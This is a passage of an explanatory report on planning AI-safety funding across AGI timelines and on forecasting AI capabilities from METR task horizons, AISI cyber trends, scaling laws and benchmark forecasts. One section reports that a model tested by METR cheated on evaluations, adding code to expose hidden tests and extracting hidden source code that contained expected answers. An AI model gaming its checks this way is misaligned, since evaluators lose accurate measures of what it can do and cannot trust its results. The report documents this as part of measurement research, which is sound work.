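A higher risk leaves more room to reduce it, but the same work won't necessarily reduce it by more. Somebody who thinks takeover is almost certain on short timelines could reasonably plan for longer ones, where success is more likely. The S-curve in Cook and Corlouer's model has the same implication. The shape of the curve therefore matters as much as the size of the risk, and nobody has any data on that shape.

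Forethought then adds a premise that it thinks people have neglected. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future afterwards is likely to be good:

benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Mia and Will each estimated the value of that future for the three dates. They multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding serious failures in how society reflects and settles its disagreements. The 2035 future was 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 one in Mia's estimates and 1.54 times in Will's. By these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

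These ratios are very fragile and almost entirely based on judgement. Mia gave a 65% chance that people with good enough values would have power in the 2035 scenario, and Will gave 19.5%. If Mia had said 50%, her estimates would have given 2035 no advantage. Forethought admits that estimates made on a different day could easily have put the short timeline ahead. Its conceptual point still holds, because a funder that ignores the value of the future is assuming that value is the same on every timeline.

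Another argument for planning around short timelines is that a funder that prepares for early AGI now can change its plans if AGI comes later, whereas one that starts too late can't recover the lost years. This argument works well for research that could start equally well in 2030, but badly for work that needs a long lead time. Forethought's examples of such work include outreach to students and support for junior politicians who may later hold more important offices.

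Forethought thinks people who already know the field and can start immediately should probably focus on shorter timelines when working to reduce takeover risk. It thinks funders of that work should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. It tentatively suggests planning for about 2045 when working to improve the future if there is no takeover, since takeover seems less likely on longer timelines and this work is only useful if people avoid one.

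None of these dates is two to five years after January 2026, when Forethought published the note. The end of 2027 is slightly too early and 2035 is much too late, so a funder planning for that window would have to guess what happens in between.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

The basic example gives the six-year project no value if the risk arrives in year four. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) disputes this, arguing that future AI researchers could finish the work, and would do it better if people had already clarified the questions. Without that partial progress, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for funding long-range research. The argument seems particularly relevant to mathematical theories of how agents should reason, which may take people decades to turn into something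 practical.

Like Open Philanthropy's version, the argument depends on AI becoming capable and trustworthy enough before the risk arrives. Someone with enough computing power must also choose to use it on the unfinished project, and the unfinished work must help more than whatever the researchers could have completed instead.

Commenters on the post disagreed about most of these. One pointed out that AI companies would control the computing power and might ignore research that their leaders didn't respect. Another replied that several companies sell access to models, and that outside researchers could continue the work as long as one company kept doing so. A third thought companies might stop selling access to their best models once those models became useful enough for cyberattacks. Others objected that the AI might itself be misaligned, or that a mistaken theory could misdirect it.

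The premises about capability and access are empirical, although they concern systems that don't exist yet and decisions that companies haven't made. Whether the unfinished work is the best use of a researcher's time is more of a judgement. One sceptical commenter guessed that short timelines make long-range research a tenth as useful.

With that discount, an unfinished six-year project in the invented example would be worth 0.4 rather than zero in the first two periods. With probabilities of 70/20/10, the project's value would rise from 0.4 to 0.76, still below the quick project's 0.92. With 50/30/20, it would rise to 1.12 and narrowly beat the three-year project, which would be worth 1.10 with the same discount for unfinished work. The hand-off argument can therefore change a close decision, but it doesn't make long projects best in general.

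### Several horizons at once

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), written twelve years after his first essay on the subject, Ord argues that slow projects lose less value than people tend to think. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and gives a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world before then, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He also accepts that direct safety work may be more neglected now than it will be later, which gives it an extra advantage that can outweigh the 20% loss.

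Ord guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would remain their best option about half the time after they took AI timelines into account. Whether it does depends on how much better it was to begin with. If it was three times as good as the alternative, it would still be the better choice even with a 50% chance of being too late.

In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages but disagreed that everyone should do only that. He would rather have people specialise in different timelines. A funder making many grants has a similar reason to spread them across timelines, because the tenth quick project on the same problem will probably add less than the first. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also considers it a mistake to choose a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise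 impact.

Ord thinks that governments do too little to prepare for AGI arriving early, while AI safety specialists may already be focusing too much on that possibility. He isn't sure about the specialists, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Funders could check this for their own projects by counting how many would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2028, 2031 or 2040.

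## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

The formulas for choosing between projects require dates as inputs. Many people estimate those dates by measuring how fast AI has been improving and extrapolating the trend. They often start from METR's task horizon because it converts test scores into hours of human work, and a month-long task in 2028 is easier to picture than a score of 85% on an exam.

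### How METR builds its series

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or a quality tester's time. People also check any runs in which the model seems to have cheated.

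As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits its curve to the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the task horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

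Individual tasks don't follow the curve closely. GPT-5 had a measured task horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
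| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's January figures. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the last row may not be strictly comparable with the others. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

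The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit. METR gets 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

### A cyber series and a general index

AISI keeps a similar series for cybersecurity, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, and AISI focuses on the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare old models with new ones.

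In November 2025, AISI estimated that this cyber task horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A planner looking two years ahead would have expected the horizon to grow 8-fold under the first estimate and about 34-fold under the second, so three months of new data roughly quadrupled the forecast. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

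Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate of the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but over two years that range implies growth by a factor of anywhere from 28 to 58.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. A point on this index has no meaning in hours or dollars, but Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% task horizon among the models METR has measured. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months.

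AISI got almost the same figure, 4.2 months, when it calculated the doubling time of METR's 80% task horizon since late 2024. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's measurements and many of the same models appear in all three series.

### Two years and five years ahead

Claude Opus 4.6 had a task horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The table, which is not a forecast, calculates how that figure would grow at three doubling times, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

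| Doubling time | Growth in 2 years | Task length in February 2028 | Growth in 5 years | Task length in February 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 13 times | About one working month | 640 times | Nearly 4 working years |
| 4 months | 64 times | Under five months | 33,000 times | About 200 working years |
| 89 days | 294 times | Nearly two years | 1.5 million times | About 9,000 working years |

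The fastest line is about 22 times as high as the slowest after two years and about 2,400 times as high after five.

The longest entries don't mean much. METR counts something as a long task only if people can't split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. It is hard to say what a single 9,000-year task would be, and nobody could time a person doing it.

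*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extended METR's original seven-month doubling trend and projected that models would complete month-long software tasks within five years, or by about 2030. If the extrapolation starts from Opus 4.6 instead, models would reach month-long tasks in January 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028, depending on the doubling time. With the same doubling times, they would reach year-long tasks at the end of 2027, in mid-2028 or in early 2030.

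Those last dates are only a little over two years apart, even though the task lengths for 2031 differ by a factor of thousands. A funder planning two to five years ahead from February 2026 could reasonably prepare for AI that can do year-long software tasks, since two of the three dates fall inside that window and the third is just before it. But this assumes that the trend continues and that the starting figure is right.

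### Which years to fit

A fit that starts in 2019 covers more history, but includes models that companies built very differently. The faster trends rely on less data. METR re-estimated only 14 models for its January suite, 11 of which had set a new record.

The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Before the January update, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Changing the tasks, with a slightly different set of models, cut the estimate to 89 days, mostly because older models scored lower and newer ones higher. The shorter doubling time raises the two-year growth factor from about 100 to nearly 300. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

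Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to be careful about the recent trend. They dropped METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this 2 to 30 minute range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond it by early 2025. A trend fitted to data starting in 2023 or 2024 therefore includes some growth that was unusually easy to achieve.

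This probably doesn't explain all of the fast growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task horizon was 60 minutes, and nine months later Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes. Both are above the easy stretch, and the increase between them amounts to a doubling about every 3.7 months, though that rate is based on just two noisy measurements.

METR tested straight-line and hyperbolic fits on its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. It doesn't use an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. If it did fit an S-curve, tiny differences in the data could produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A planner therefore can't use past data to determine whether growth will level off at tasks that take a month or a century.

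### An uncertain starting point

Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. At four months per doubling, the low end would grow to about two months of work after two years, and the high end to just over two years of work. Getting from the low end to the high end would take more than 14 months at that rate. METR's David Rein stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

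An error in the doubling time compounds over the planning horizon, but an error in the starting point makes the extrapolation wrong by the same factor throughout. If the true starting point was 6 hours rather than 12, the extrapolation is twice as high as it should be after both two years and five.

The interval is so wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. AISI's cyber suite has 6 tasks that long.

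*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the normal difference between one person and another could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

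This makes sense, because if every human completion time were off by the same proportion, every model's task horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the doubling time would also be wrong, because the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

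### What counts as success

A 50% success rate is much easier to reach than 80%. On METR's older suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% task horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If both figures double every four months, models will reach 80% success on five-hour tasks nearly 14 months after they reach 50%. At 196 days per doubling, the delay is 22 months.

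Putting these two figures into the formula gives *k* ≈ 0.58. On that curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed 98% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. This is a rough illustration, because METR doesn't publish figures for very high success rates. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a funder worried about AI systems running a power station would care more about very high success rates than about the 50% point.

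Estimates of a model's task horizon also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In some submissions, the model included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR estimated the model's task horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these attempts. If task horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals at least 18 months of progress.

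The best figure depends on the purpose. An employer who wants reliable software would count cheating as failure. A security team might be more worried about a model that broke into the test than about one that passed it honestly.

### Test tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so artificial, and its human testers so few and unrepresentative, that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks, which rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources and never involve working with other agents. It has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the length of tasks AI can complete differs greatly between them. This suggests that the growth rate may carry over to other work better than the task length does.

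The companies' own data support the objection about levels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on its internal work, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% task horizon of perhaps two hours on real AI research, far below the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released in February. Naam calculates an 80% task horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's. He estimates that popular extrapolations of METR's chart are more than 30 times too high for this kind of work.

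He also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 35% of tasks twice as long by October, so the task length at which they succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. If both findings are right, the length of tasks that models can sometimes complete has grown faster than the length they can complete reliably, and METR's assumption that the 50% and 80% trends run in parallel may not hold for real work.

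### Tests that run out

METR more than doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but by early May it could no longer reliably measure the best models. AISI's cyber suite had the same problem, since Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a task horizon.

Tests designed to last have done only a little better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected the set in between. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the puzzles in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's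 newest model had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Benchmark saturation can leave a gap in the measurements just when the trend may be changing, and a funder writing a plan for 2029 will probably need tests that nobody has built yet.

On 20 November 2026, METR released an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when the work required judgement.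 When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exponential trend on tasks that software can check may therefore continue for years without automating the work of deciding what to study.

### Slower growth in computing power

Past progress came during a period when companies were increasing their computing power very quickly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill and colleagues assume that the two growth rates stay in proportion:

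future task-horizon growth = (past task-horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's compute doubled every six months while its task horizon doubled every four months. If its compute then doubled only once a year, its task horizon would double every eight months. The task horizon would grow 8-fold over two years instead of 64-fold, and about 180-fold over five years instead of 33,000-fold.

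Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio from OpenAI's models and used the company's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030. A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, because models reach the near ones while compute is still growing fast. Models reach a given task length at 80% success later than at 50%, so a slowdown delays the 80% milestone more. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would hardly affect a two-year plan made in 2026, but it could make a five-year plan badly wrong.

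The proportionality is the weak point, because it would no longer hold if companies found a way to improve their models faster without increasing compute any faster. There is now some evidence that one company has done this.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, better models could help produce the next ones sooner, and the doubling time would shrink. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to find out whether this is happening. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff.

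Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

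Outsiders could easily have missed this because the estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. A planner who uses only public releases may be working with data several months old.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. METR pointed out that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about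 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Writing code 12 times as fast may also speed up research by much less, because researchers may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much".

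In a more direct test in July 2026, METR asked six AI models to shorten the training time of a small language model that volunteers had already made about 33 times faster to train. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each attempt had a budget of up to $10,000. The two best models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. For budgets above about $3,300, people were better value than any of the AI models. These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic a few months later, because the AI models there were better and people mostly used them as assistants.

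METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Twelve months is also only half of a two-year planning horizon.

A small change in the doubling time can matter a great deal over two to five years. In three hypothetical cases, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

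| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 10.8 months | 415 times | No finite answer |
| The same time | 12 months | 64 times | 33,000 times |
| 10% more time | 13.2 months | 30 times | 780 times |

The first row has no five-year answer because its doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, so the formula reaches infinity before then. In a real system, something would have to slow the growth first. After a year or so, the three cases differ by only about ten weeks, while the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's task horizon alone is equivalent to more than a year of growth. A planner would therefore struggle to tell the cases apart until much of the two years had passed.

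## Experiments in predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

Extending a trend such as METR's requires guessing both which models companies will build and what those models will be able to do. The problem should be easier once a company has chosen its next model's size, data and compute. Researchers have become good at predicting such a model's average error, but they are much less reliable at predicting particular skills, which matter more for safety planning.

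### What a scaling law predicts

In pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training runs get larger. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

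L(C) = aC^b + c

Here *C* is training compute, and researchers estimate the other three numbers from smaller models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The floor *c* stays, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 2.5, the floor is 1.5 and *b* is −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, so three successive increases lower the loss to 2.39, then 2.29, then 2.21.

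OpenAI fitted its curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. Other attempts have gone less well. The widely used Chinchilla formula treats the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data separately. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small models and the large ones grew.

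A company that knows its next model's loss still doesn't know what the model can do. The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and an ability such as finding security flaws affects only a tiny part of that text. The training data matter too. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the loss corresponds well to a model's abilities as long as the data stay the same, but a company can easily change its data between one model and the next.

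OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding skill on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were close for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method only works for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, while safety planners often worry about abilities that no current model has.

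### Sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted scores on eight tests against training compute and found that the scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of compute, then rose sharply. GPT-3 models got almost no arithmetic right until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³.

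One of the tests, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance using far more compute, without the design changes they had suggested. Forecasters who had trusted the developers' explanation would have expected progress to require a new kind of model.

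The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer needs *L* correct tokens in a row, the probability of getting the whole answer right is roughly *p*^*L*. A gradual rise in *p* can then produce a sudden rise in the score.

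The same arithmetic applies to a task with 20 steps that must all succeed, if failures are independent:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, a test of 50 such tasks would more likely than not show no successes. A researcher might conclude that the model lacked the ability, even though it was already completing most of the steps.

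Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

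Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could hide gradual progress, but they noted that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer for a model to get partly right. The 2023 result explains some of these jumps, since a smoother score removed LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others.

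For safety planning, the strict score is often the right one. An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a network may get nothing, so the danger can rise quickly as the success rate per step goes from 90% to 99%. Measuring the steps as well as the whole task is useful because it can give earlier warning. The table simplifies this a lot, because a real attacker can notice a failed step and try again.

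### Why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict

A smoother score doesn't always make a model's abilities easier to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to how multiple-choice scores are calculated. Researchers start with the probability the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. They then compare it with the probabilities of the wrong answers on the list and mark the model right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

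Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 2% and the three wrong answers 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. It gets the question right because the correct answer has the highest probability. A larger model gives the correct answer 6% but one wrong answer 8%, so it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct answer has tripled. A forecaster therefore has to predict the wrong answers' probabilities as well as the correct answer's to predict the score.

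Performance on multiple-choice questions often becomes harder to predict from compute once the probability of the correct answer is compared with the probabilities of the listed wrong answers. In one set of science questions, the probability of the correct answer rose with compute, with a correlation above 0.75, on about 90% of questions. After the comparison, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered the share further. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to frontier models, but the comparison works the same way at any size.

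Averaging many questions can smooth out some of this, but in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tests. On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or followed no clear trend. Small details of the setup also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved steadily in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

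Other papers report more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple curve in training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its errors on individual tokens. Across 66 tests, the network's predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may overcome the difficulties, so these results don't really contradict their work. But a forecaster still can't assume that a new test will be predictable.

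### Forecasting from models that already exist

Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models just to fit a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer built in a similar way but at different sizes.

They first compressed each model's scores on standard benchmarks into a few numbers. This works because a model that is good at one test is usually good at others, and a single number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. They then assumed two relationships:

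capability ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

score on a harder task ≈ σ(β × capability + α)

The parameters θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Ruan and colleagues applied the same idea with three capability numbers instead of one.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The method worked well on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. In a separate test, it predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models' scores. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them on 20 models released by 1 September. The predictions were again accurate.

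This method requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks. A safety team can use it in the week after a release to estimate how well the model would do on an expensive test of hacking skill, but a funder planning for 2029 can't, because the models of that year have no scores yet.

### A dated forecast for AI agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided this problem by starting their forecast from the date. They fitted a straight line to the best models' Chatbot Arena ratings over time, then used an S-curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

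They compared six versions of the method on 38 models by fitting each version to earlier models and predicting later ones. The version above had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from release date gave an error of 12.5 points, and predicting them from compute gave 11.9. The best version had an error of 8.2 points. It used a summary of benchmark scores instead of the Arena ratings, but those scores weren't available for every frontier model.

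Forecasts published in February 2025 predicted how well models would do on three agent benchmarks in January 2026, both with a simple set-up and with the best public set-ups. The simple set-up gave the model a few basic tools, while the best public ones often included instructions written for the benchmark or let the model compute for longer.

| Benchmark | Work it tests | Simple set-up | Best public set-up |
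|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity exercises | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering (expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest published before the forecast date. The 87% forecast was about six points too high, a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it would be too low, because their method ignored the extra computation that newer models use when they answer. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it assumed their own simple set-up.

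The benchmark's faults are large enough to explain a six-point difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might still score only 84%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), companies report most frontier scores themselves, and outside checks come weeks or months later.

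Pimpale and colleagues were much less certain about when models would reach high scores. Their 95% interval for when a model would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for matching the expert baseline on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help planners choose between a two-year and a five-year horizon.

### Better results without a new training run

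With Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. With another set-up, a model of the same name solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models using the simple set-up would reach 90% in January 2028, nearly two years later than models using the best public set-ups. Better tools and instructions could therefore bring an ability forward by most of a two-year planning horizon without anyone training a larger model.

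Extra computation at answer time can have a similar effect. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once. In practice, attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the chance is usually lower. Extra attempts also only help if somebody can tell which one worked. A program can check whether code passes its tests, and an attacker can see whether a password opened an account, but a ten-year policy recommendation is harder to check.

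Post-training has become harder to leave out of a forecast. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training on human feedback, so a forecast based on pre-training alone would have lost little accuracy. A year later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that came before this kind of training, and warned that it might invalidate their predictions.

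Testing a new technique on small models can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which post-training on written instructions worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved much larger ones. Ruan and colleagues had more success predicting the gains from two answer-time techniques. In one, the model writes out its reasoning, and in the other, it answers several times and takes the most common answer. They could do this because both techniques already existed, so they had data on how much each one helped weaker models.

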